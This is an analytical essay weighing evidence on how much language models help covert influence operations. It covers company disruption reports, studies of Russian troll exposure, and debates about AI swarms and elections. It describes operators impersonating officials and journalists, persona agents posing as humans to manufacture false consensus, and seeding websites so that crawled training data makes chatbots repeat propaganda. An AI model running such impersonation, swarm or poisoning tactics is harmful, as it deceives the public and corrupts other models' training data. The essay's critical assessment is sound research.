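Dark Clark's operators appear to have controlled a research organization called the Social Research Center through an invented woman named Mia Clark. The center presented itself as a platform for research on Latin America's relations with India. Its Latin American employees seem to have done the research in good faith, without knowing that they worked for Russians. According to an OpenAI passage quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), these employees, not ChatGPT, produced most of the center's original content.

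The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. They also discussed salaries and hiring with it, according to the Taiwanese news report *OpenAI 揭發俄羅斯伊朗假記者 AI 虛假身分滲透西方媒體* (何, 2026). The operator in Bangui had used Claude for much the same office work. A smaller share of the Dark Clark requests produced fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online. Some false claims spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

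The campaign's best result began with an email in which, the operators said, they posed as an education authority in Lima, Peru, and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera. Many Poles revile Bandera, a nationalist leader, because his movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school held such an event. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) recounts that after Polish media covered the story, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

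That response put Dark Clark in Category Five. It was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI did not take their reports at face value. It had independent evidence for the press coverage, but the link from the email to the event depends partly on the operators' own claims.

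Dark Clark's rating therefore provides almost no evidence of uplift from AI. People produced most of the operation's content, and the employees resemble the unwitting writers whom the Internet Research Agency recruited for PeaceData in 2020, as OpenAI itself notes. AI may even have hurt the operators more than it helped them. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that using ChatGPT to save work had helped get them caught.

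#### Bogus Bylines

The Iranian operation is better evidence that a model can help with distribution. Its operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and had it draft emails offering the articles to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles published under these names in roughly a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers. OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a commercial firm but could not identify the firm.

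Linvill considered AI more than a shortcut here because it made the writing authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thought a similar Iranian operation would have struggled a few years earlier. If he was right, content and distribution were less separate in this case than Nimmo's distinction suggests. An editor who would reject an argument in awkward English may publish it in good English, which gives the writer access to the outlet's readers.

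But some of the placements required less than this. One of the invented journalists posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site where anyone can sign up and publish without prior staff review. Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, is a more substantial example, with at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors, according to a count cited by NPR. An Iranian operation had got a false story into Reuters even before chatbots, so AI was useful for this tactic but not essential.

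### Did established outlets bring more reach than volume?

OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. It says operations that placed material in real media outlets tended to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts. Anthropic likewise found that operations reached the most real people when state media distributed their content. The table compares the cases above.

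| Operation | Who ran it | Output | Distribution | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan posts | One marketer | Batches of 50 posts | Fake accounts and local influencers | One |
| Storm-2035 | Iranian operators | Posts with 150–350 views each | Accounts posing as Latinos | One |
| French news sites | Advertising agency | 8,913 articles | About 70 of its own sites and more than 300 X accounts | Two |
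| Malaysian campaign | Istanbul technology company | Fake news, false dossiers and artificial views | About 1,000 fake accounts and its own news site | Two |
| Bogus Bylines, comments | Probably a commercial firm | Batches of comments | Social media | Two |
| Bangladeshi fake news | One person | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | Channels on three video and social platforms | Three |
| Burke Institute | Russian operators | A false expert community and posts promoting it | Its own site and several platforms | Three (low end) |
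| Bogus Bylines, articles | Probably the same firm | Almost 100 articles | Roughly a dozen online outlets | Four |
| Central African campaign | Operator linked to Politology | Daily scripts and stories | FM radio, Telegram and local news | Four |
| Dark Clark | Russian group with unwitting staff | Research, fake documents and audio | A front organization, schools and the press | Five |

Volume does not predict the rating. LKM published about 90 times as many articles as the invented Iranian journalists placed, but its operation was rated two categories lower. The fairest comparison is within Bogus Bylines, because the same operators used the same company's models for both the articles, which reached Category Four, and the comments, which reached Category Two.

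But the pattern results partly from how the scale defines its categories. Category Four requires pickup by mainstream media, so an operation that places an article in a mainstream outlet earns that rating even if nobody reads it. Comparing ratings therefore cannot show whether outlets bring more readers, and the audience figures needed to test this are scarce.

The available figures support the pattern only weakly. The Iranian comments got few views, likes or replies, which is evidence of poor reach whatever their category. But most of the Iranian articles reportedly drew little response on social media either. An outlet's two million Facebook followers are its potential audience. If one follower in 1,000 read a given article, it would have 2,000 readers. Anthropic doesn't say how many people listened to Radio Lengo Songo.

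Material prepared for state media can still reach a small audience. Anthropic found four people using Claude to prepare material for Russian state outlets such as Sputnik and RT. Some of it went on air, but one Telegram post that matched Claude's text had only about 2,000 views.

Stop News had more views than that without any established outlet. Its YouTube channel listed about 255,000 views across 50 videos, and one TikTok video had 63,300. OpenAI saw no evidence that other people had shared the videos or that the media had cited them. An operator could also get about as many views as the YouTube channel by publishing many posts that each get few. At 250 views each, 1,000 posts like Storm-2035's would have 250,000 views. Some of those views would come from bots or from people who saw several of the posts. The operation would stay in Category One of the scale however many posts the operator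 added.

The operations also differed in who ran them. The radio station had been on the air for years, and Dark Clark had employees in Latin America, so their operators might have found an audience by other means. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the companies' pattern suggests. Publishing more was not enough for these operators, and those with access to real outlets could reach people who were not looking for their material. How many people they reached is unknown.

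#### Similar operations with different ratings

Anthropic rated the Bangladeshi operation one category higher than the French one, although it found no evidence that either had reached a wider audience. Category Three is supposed to require breakouts on several platforms, which the French operation did not have.

The Bangladeshi operation would meet this rule if independent people had picked up the videos and posted them on their own channels, but Anthropic doesn't establish who owned the channels. If the operator owned them, the campaign had only posted its material in several places, as LKM did. The difference between the two ratings therefore depends on who owned the channels, and it doesn't show that a single Bangladeshi operator using a chatbot outperformed a French agency.

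Anthropic applied the rule unevenly in other cases too. It rated an operation directed from the United Arab Emirates Category Three, explaining that the activity ran across several social media platforms. BBS's campaign also ran across several platforms, but Anthropic rated it Category Two because there was no breakout. A one-category difference between two of these operations is therefore weak evidence that one reached more people.

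The scale is also a poor measure of the most personal operation in the report. People linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization, an Iranian opposition group in exile, had an AI agent imitate a real activist and hold political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know he was being imitated. They also sent a fabricated news headline to more than 30 people at once from impersonation accounts. Anthropic put the operation in Category Two. Thirty people who trust the sender may be more likely to believe a false story than thousands who scroll past it, and in the persuasion experiments, models were most persuasive in conversation. Nobody measured whether these contacts changed their minds.

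### The operators whom companies do not see

Each company can investigate only its own users. Neither company has records of an operator who runs an open-weight model at home, and their records show only part of the work of an operator who uses several commercial models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that operators may use different models at different points in their work. The Bangladeshi case seems to be an example, since Claude's records contained the text but not the pictures.

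Tips from other organizations have helped AI companies find operations. Anthropic found the Kenyan marketer after OpenAI told it that banned activity had returned to OpenAI's service, and it found the operator in Bangui after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner. These cases also suggest that the companies' own systems can miss operations, or at least take longer to find them.

An operation that publishes nearly 9,000 articles in a fixed format is easier to detect than one that publishes a few ordinary-looking posts a week. As a hypothetical example, if 20 large operations and 200 small ones used a chatbot, and the company caught 60% of the large ones and 5% of the small ones, it would catch 12 large operations and 10 small ones. Most of its cases would be large, even though small operations outnumbered large ones ten to one. The shortage of amateurs in these reports is therefore weak evidence that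 few amateurs are trying.

The companies then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's report covers nine operations, and OpenAI's 30 amount to about one a month, but readers cannot tell from either figure how many operations the company investigated or suspected. A company might prefer cases that are unusual, that involve a hostile government or that show its investigators at their best. It also has a commercial interest in reporting that misuse of its product achieved little. In the data center campaign, OpenAI was investigating attacks on its own industry, and a related group of accounts was spreading false claims about ChatGPT. Outsiders have to rely heavily on the judgment of an interested party, although the company's interest does not make its findings wrong.

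Detection may also partly explain the low reach. Anthropic says it stopped the French operation before the agency could build a real audience. That explanation is less convincing here than it would be for an operation that had barely started, because the agency had already published 8,913 articles, a fairly thorough test of whether volume alone would attract attention.

### Estimates of uplift without a comparison

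Anthropic says that Claude let operators with few resources work on a far larger scale than they could have managed alone, and that it gave Iranian state-aligned users planning documents that would otherwise have required a fully staffed office. OpenAI describes a smaller effect in its two October cases. It says they "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and that AI made some of the work easier.

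These are informed opinions, but neither company measured what the operators could have done without its model. The companies can see the requests and the output, but calculating uplift also requires that baseline, which can greatly change the result. At a hypothetical price of $10 an article, human writers would have charged LKM about $89,000 for its 8,913 articles. AI would have made the campaign possible for a customer with only $5,000, but would only have saved money for a customer willing to pay the full amount.

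The Kenyan marketer's gain is easier to estimate. At the midpoint speeds in Musser's cost model, writing 50 posts by hand takes about three hours and 20 minutes, and getting 50 usable ones from a language model takes about 45 minutes. The language model would save roughly two and a half hours per batch, or less when the marketer had already drafted the posts. But the marketer could have done the work without it, and the posts still reached hardly anyone.

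The companies could get better evidence from their own bans. When Anthropic closed LKM's account, it knew the date and had a list of the agency's websites, so researchers could count the articles on those sites in the weeks before and after. If output collapsed and did not recover, the agency had probably depended on Claude and could not easily replace it. If output returned to normal within days, Claude offered little that the agency could not get elsewhere, perhaps from another chatbot. Anthropic also shares its findings with other companies, so a drop in output could instead be the result of a platform removing the agency's accounts in the same week.

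## Comparison with earlier fears about internet disinformation

Influence operations from before ChatGPT provide a rough baseline for what operators can do without a language model. Researchers have had years to study who saw them and whether they changed anyone's mind.

The fear that language models will help low-skilled actors run influence operations resembles an earlier fear about the internet. After Britain voted to leave the European Union and the United States elected Donald Trump in 2016, many people concluded that the internet had made it easy for small groups to sway elections. Anyone could now publish for free, pose as somebody else and pay to show a message to a chosen kind of voter.

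### The Internet Research Agency and Cambridge Analytica

Much of this fear centered on two organizations. One was the Internet Research Agency, whose covert American campaign The New York Times called "the Pearl Harbor of the social media age". In July 2016 the agency had more than 80 employees working on the campaign, according to *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* (Almond, Du and Vogel, 2022). They worked 12-hour shifts, day and night, and posted at times that suited American readers. Twitter later released 2.9 million English-language tweets from 3,841 accounts that it linked to the agency. Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen Russian state-sponsored material over two years.

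Cambridge Analytica was a political consultancy that sold microtargeting, the use of personal data to decide which message each voter sees. Popular accounts credited it with an outsized influence on the 2016 Brexit referendum and US presidential election. Simon and Altay (2025) doubt this in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a review of the evidence on AI and elections. The studies they cite find that matching political advertisements to people's personalities has small effects at best, and that targeting on more than a few characteristics adds little. These studies tested the technique rather than the firm's own campaigns, but they give little reason to believe the campaigns were as powerful as people thought.

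### Who saw the covert accounts

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, surveyed 1,496 Americans during the 2016 campaign and collected the posts of every Twitter account the respondents followed. They could count how many posts from known Russian accounts had appeared in each person's feed, but not how many the person had read.

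About 63% of the sample had at least one such post in their feed, which implies that about 32 million Americans did. But 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposures. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about four posts a day from Russian accounts, 35 from politicians and 106 from national news organizations. The median number of Russian posts was zero. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many in their feeds as Democrats or independents did, so the agency mostly reached people who already favored Trump.

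*How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used better data, because Meta records which posts appear on users' screens. It covered 49 networks that Meta had removed for deceiving people about who was behind them. Thirteen tried to manipulate public debate, and 36 used politics to make money. Between June 2020 and February 2021, at least 37 million American adults on Facebook (15% of active users) and 3 million on Instagram saw content from these networks.

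Just three of the networks reached more than 70% of those people, while eight reached fewer than 1,000 Facebook users each. The table gives the approximate American audience of five networks on the two platforms.

| Network | Who ran it | Users reached |
|---|---|---|
| Rally Forge | An American marketing firm working for the nonprofit Turning Point USA | 13.4 million |
| FMO27 | A group from Kosovo | 10.5 million |
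| Naval Gazing | Chinese operators | 136,000 |
| PeaceData | The Internet Research Agency | 15,500 |
| GRU network | Russian military intelligence | 2,000 |

The Kosovo group is the most relevant to low-skilled actors. It used six fake accounts and a comedy page it had taken over, and posted memes and links to websites that copied their text from Fox News. It reached nearly 700 times as many people as PeaceData, for which the Internet Research Agency had recruited real writers. PeaceData ran for less time before Meta removed it, but that can't explain much of the gap. The Kosovo group got its text from Fox News and part of its audience from the comedy page, so a chatbot would have added little to either.

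The largest networks reached most of their audience because other people reshared their posts. Rally Forge's own accounts reached 1.3 million Facebook users, while accounts outside the network spread its posts to 13 million. Across all the networks, fewer than 6% of the Facebook users who saw the content reshared it.

These figures measure only reach, and in a weak sense, since Facebook counts a view once a post has been visible for a quarter of a second. Among study participants who saw any of this content in the 41 days before the election, it made up an average of 0.3% of the political content they saw. However, the count leaves out comments, which Rally Forge used heavily, and any networks that Meta never caught. Appel and colleagues also could not independently check Meta's decisions about which accounts belonged to each network.

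### Whether exposure changed opinions

Eady and colleagues asked the same people about eight policy issues before the 2016 campaign and again near its end. Those with more Russian posts in their feeds did not move measurably toward Trump's positions or come to see the candidates as further apart. For 17 of the 18 outcomes, the study could rule out a relationship with exposure larger than 0.2 standard deviations. It also found no meaningful relationship between exposure and how people voted.

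Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, reached a similar result. They surveyed 1,239 frequent Twitter users in October and November 2017 and found no substantial effect of interacting with the agency's accounts on six measures of political attitudes and behavior. The people most likely to interact with the accounts followed mostly politicians and commentators from their own side, so they may have had little room to become more partisan.

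This is much weaker evidence than the sample size suggests. Only 44 people interacted with the accounts for the first time between the surveys, and the researchers compared them with 1,106 who never had. By the usual rule for statistical power, such a comparison can reliably detect only effects of at least about 0.43 standard deviations, unless other information about the participants reduces the noise. In the stealth-persuasion experiment by Velez and colleagues, one openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, so the comparison could have missed an effect of that size. Another analysis included 213 people who had interacted with the accounts and also found no effect, but it measured only how liberal or conservative people called themselves, which rarely changes quickly.

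Appel and colleagues also had survey data for two of the moneymaking networks. People who had seen the networks' posts were worse at telling true news from false, but most of that difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for what people were like beforehand. The researchers warn against treating this as evidence for or against an effect, because people who see such posts may differ from others in ways the survey didn't measure.

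One study found evidence to the contrary. Almond and colleagues found that the Russian accounts posted 35% less on Russian public holidays. Americans don't observe these holidays, so the drop in posts might explain a change in American politics on those days. In 2016 election betting markets, the Democrats' odds were best on Russian holidays.

The idea is clever, but the betting data cover only about 14 of the holidays, so a few coincidences could produce the pattern. Betting odds also measure what traders expect, and traders who follow Twitter closely might react to a change in the mood on Twitter even if no voter does. It would also be surprising if one quiet day had a visible effect on an election when the typical Twitter user had no Russian posts in their feed.

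### What these studies could miss

An effect too small for a survey to detect could still decide a close election. Eady and colleagues' estimates are consistent with Trump gaining up to 0.78 percentage points among Twitter users. Each voter who switches from Clinton to Trump changes the margin by two votes, so the margin among those users could have moved by up to about 1.6 points. About 21% of American adults used Twitter. If they voted at the same rate as everyone else, the margin across the whole electorate would have moved by up to about 0.33 points.

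That would have been enough to decide Michigan, which Trump won by 0.23 points, but not Wisconsin, which he won by 0.77. Clinton needed more than Michigan to win. Russian posts on Twitter are therefore unlikely to have decided the election, assuming their effect was about the same in every state. The study doesn't cover Facebook, Instagram or the hacked emails of the Democratic Party.

These studies also compare people who saw the posts with people who didn't, so they miss any effect that reaches both groups. For example, Eric Trump, Donald Trump Jr. and Kellyanne Conway, who managed Trump's campaign, all posted information from @TEN_GOP, a likely Russian account, before the election. If a politician or journalist repeats a false story, it reaches people who never saw the original account, and the comparison underestimates the story's influence.

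Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had succeeded. News coverage of the campaign could have made people doubt the election whether or not they used Twitter. Exaggerated reports about AI propaganda could create similar distrust now.

Unlike persuasion, harassment needs very little reach. If a hundred accounts threaten a local reporter until she stops covering a story, the operation has succeeded without persuading any of her readers. A language model could therefore give a low-skilled actor more uplift in harassment than in persuasion. None of these studies measured this, and a national survey would almost certainly not include the reporter.

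### What each technology made easier

The internet and language models lowered different barriers for a propagandist.

| Task | The internet and social media | Language models | What still stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing | Made it almost free | Add little | Platforms remove posts and accounts |
| Writing | People still had to write or copy each post | Produce drafts for about a cent each | Someone has to judge whether a draft fits |
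| Translation | Free tools gave a rough version | Write fluently in major languages | Local knowledge and less common languages |
| Conversation | One person could manage only a few at a time | Can hold thousands at once | Strangers have to want to talk |
| Account management | Made accounts cheap, but people had to run them | Can run accounts as agents, at least in simulations | Bans, phone checks and unreliable vendors |
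| Attention | Let posts spread through shares and advertisements | Give little direct help | Readers have limited time and many other things to read |

In an influence operation, language models save the most labor on writing. If all 80 of the Internet Research Agency staff who targeted Americans had written posts, Musser's midpoint figures imply that about 18 people reviewing a model's drafts could have matched their output, saving 62 salaries. But the agency already produced millions of tweets, and most Twitter users rarely or never saw them, so cheaper writing would not have solved its main problem, which was reaching people.

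Automated conversation is a bigger change. A government that wanted to argue with 10,000 people at once used to need a very large staff. A single operator can now use a model to hold that many conversations, and the model's arguments are also better than most people's. The fear that led OpenAI to delay GPT-2 in 2019 was mostly about mass-produced text. The strongest current arguments for concern are about conversation and about agents that manage many accounts.

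### The skeptics' case

In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. They responded to the common claims that AI would produce more misinformation, make it more convincing and tailor it to each reader.

On quantity, they argue that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. False stories are already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user reads very few. Most readers of these stories belong to a small group of people who distrust institutions or are strongly partisan, and who can already find as much as they want. More false stories would matter only if this group could not find enough, or if everyone else had attention to spare.

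On quality, they point out that propagandists have had Photoshop for decades and often don't bother with it, because a crude picture that supports the right story works well enough. They also note that AI can improve reliable news, which people see far more often than misinformation. They estimate that AI would therefore have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip the balance toward misinformation.

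On personalization, they argue that a model can tailor a message but doesn't remove the cost of getting it to people, and that tailored political messages have only small effects anyway. Later experiments, including the large British ones by Hackenburg and colleagues, have largely supported the second claim.

The argument about demand is persuasive for websites that people have to seek out, and it helps explain why thousands of AI-written articles can attract almost no readers. It is less persuasive for comments, because someone who doesn't want misinformation may still see 40 fake replies when reading the comments under a popular video. Those replies may not even contain false statements.

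The 20-to-100 estimate also uses a very high threshold: people reading as much misleading news as reliable news. If one in 50 news items that people read is misleading, the appeal of misleading news relative to reliable news would have to grow 49-fold to reach that threshold. A society could have a serious problem long before then. A small effect on society also doesn't rule out a large uplift for one operator. AI might hardly change what the average voter reads and still allow one person in Bangladesh to produce 300 false stories.

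In a footnote, Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside the possibility that chatbots could pose as real people, form relationships and later pass on misinformation, calling it "entirely speculative at the moment".

### AI swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), which *Science* later published, discusses this possibility. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a group of agents that have stable identities and memories, coordinate with each other, vary what they write, adapt to people's responses, need little human supervision and can work on several platforms.

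In their account, a swarm persuades people mainly by creating a false consensus. People often judge an opinion by how many of their peers seem to hold it. If 50 apparently unrelated members of a gardening group begin to complain about the same candidate, other members may conclude that people like them dislike her, even if no single complaint was convincing. The agents could spend months discussing gardening first. Each agent would also have its own style and schedule, which would make the group harder to detect.

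Schroeder, Cha and colleagues cite the study of Russian accounts on Twitter and accept that it found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that the Internet Research Agency depended on people, which limited how much it could post and how quickly it could learn from results, and that AI can remove those limits.

That is only partly convincing, because the agency's results had other causes too. In the last month of the 2016 campaign, its posts made up about 3% of the political posts in the average feed, counting those from politicians and national news organizations. If a swarm posted ten times as much and its exposure rose in proportion, that share would be about 22%. But most exposures came from ordinary users' retweets, and people don't retweet ten times as much because more posts are available. The swarm would also have to reach different people, since the agency's posts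 went mostly to those who already agreed. Agents that chose their communities carefully might manage that, so better targeting is a stronger reason than greater volume to think swarms would be more effective.

The prediction that swarms will improve themselves through millions of small experiments faces a similar problem. An agent comparing two messages would need about 163,000 views of each to reliably distinguish a click rate of 1.1% from one of 1.0%. That is hundreds of times as many views as a typical post by the Iranian operation Storm-2035 got. Distinguishing 2% from 1% would still take about 2,300 views of each message. A swarm with a large audience could learn quickly, but a beginner's swarm would have too few readers to learn much from clicks. It might learn more from what people say in conversation.

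Schroeder, Cha and colleagues also describe a way to spread propaganda without attracting human readers. An operator can fill the web with articles meant for the programs that collect training text for language models, in the hope that chatbots will later repeat the claims. They cite the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, whose hundreds of websites duplicate one another's articles, are awkward to use and get few visitors. These features fit their explanation, but propaganda sites that had tried and failed to attract readers would also get few visitors.

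#### The October 2026 paper on Africa

Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, are more cautious about the present. They find no clear evidence yet that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They divide the use of AI in such operations into four levels:

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
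| AI-assisted content | Writes, translates and varies messages | Run the whole campaign |
| Coordinated personas | Supports many accounts with distinct identities | Direct most of what the accounts do |
| Adaptive campaigns | Changes messages and targets in response to readers | Supervise less closely |
| Goal-revising swarms | Changes its own intermediate goals and reassigns tasks | Possibly very little |

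Most of the operations Anthropic and OpenAI have described fit the first two levels. The French agency's news sites fit the first, and the Istanbul company's thousand accounts fit the second.

Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect mixed teams of people and AI to become a problem before autonomous swarms do. People would supply local knowledge, established accounts and community trust, and the AI would add volume, translation and variety. Ethiopia's government, for instance, already has a "media army" and paid influencers, and its supporters have circulated AI-generated videos and songs about the country's claim to a Red Sea port.

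This division of labor could help local amateurs more than foreign ones. A foreigner with a chatbot would still lack local knowledge and trust, while a local activist may have both and be short only of time, as the Bangladeshi operator seems to have been.

Language models perform worse in many African languages than in English, which makes it harder to run a convincing campaign in those languages. But the software that platforms use to find fake accounts and hate speech also performs worse in them. An operator can make up for a model's poor grasp of a language by hiring one fluent speaker, while a platform would need moderators for every language its users write in.

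Many people in Africa are also out of a swarm's direct reach. In 2025 about 36% of people there used the internet, compared with 74% worldwide, and radio was the most common source of news in a survey of 38 African countries. Claims can still spread from the internet to radio, since many journalists, politicians and religious leaders are online. A study of individual users' feeds would miss this effect too.

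### The skeptics' reply

Simon and Altay's 2025 review covers several of the same arguments as the paper on swarms, though they did not address that paper directly. They doubt that large amounts of AI content will confuse most voters, because most people rely on a few news sources they already know. A fake account can imitate a journalist's style much more easily than it can imitate a newspaper's reputation.

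They are also skeptical that close relationships with AI would change people's politics, since even romantic partners who live together for years seem to change each other's political views very little. Couples mostly agree because people choose partners who already think as they do.

The comparison is a useful check on the more dramatic predictions, but it fits swarms imperfectly. A swarm imitates a whole circle of acquaintances rather than a single partner, and the argument about false consensus depends on many people appearing to agree. Simon and Altay also note that people who befriend chatbots remain aware that the chatbots are artificial, but this does not protect people from an agent that poses as a human, such as a retired nurse from Ohio.

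The experiment by Velez and colleagues supports the skeptics more strongly. Hidden persuasion had almost no effect in it, largely because the subject seldom came up. An agent in a gardening group would have the same problem, since it would have to talk mostly about gardening to stay believable. But the experiment used one chatbot per person, so it couldn't test whether 50 chatbots would have more effect than one.

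A fair test would place several agents in real online groups whose members had agreed to take part in a study of deception, and vary how many of the agents expressed the same opinion. If 20 agents shifted members' opinions no more than one did, the case that swarms are more persuasive than single agents would be much weaker. Until someone runs such a test, the skeptics' evidence is stronger for ordinary posts and advertisements than for groups of agents that hold conversations.

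### Elections from 2024 to 2026

The 2024 elections were the first large test of these predictions. About half the world's population could vote in the national elections of 2023 and 2024, and some commentators had warned of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". Simon and Altay conclude that this did not happen. People used AI mostly for entertainment, satire and saving time, and politicians and the mainstream media had far more influence than AI did.

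In India, researchers examined about two million WhatsApp messages. Of the 1,858 that had gone viral, fewer than two dozen, or about 1%, contained AI-generated content. This is good evidence that deepfakes did not dominate what Indians shared, but it is probably weaker evidence about written propaganda, because a reader can't easily tell whether a model translated or reworded a message.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues cite some of the same elections as evidence that AI interference is "no longer hypothetical", since deepfakes appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. The two papers don't really contradict each other, because theirs is about whether people used AI and the other is about whether it made much difference.

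American campaigns also show how much competition a small operator faces. In the 2024 presidential election, campaigns spent $1.35 billion on advertisements on Google and Meta alone. Even spending on that scale may have little effect. In an experiment before the 2020 election, researchers removed political advertisements from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks and found no effect on turnout or on their views of the candidates. An amateur with a chatbot and $100 is unlikely to have more influence through ordinary posts.

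Most evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from AI companies' investigations, which found many operations with few readers and a handful that reached established outlets. Ahmed and Doyle's tests of image generators suggest that an amateur could still easily make election deepfakes before the US midterms of November 2026, but the tests did not measure how many voters saw such images.

Measuring that requires data that only the platforms hold, and it can take years. Appel and colleagues published their count for the 2020 election more than five years after the vote. A similar delay would put the first good estimate for the 2026 midterms in about 2032, when the models operators used will be long out of date. Platforms could shorten the wait by keeping records of the networks they remove and sharing those records with researchers, including records of networks run only for profit, which reached more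 Facebook users in 2020 than political networks did.
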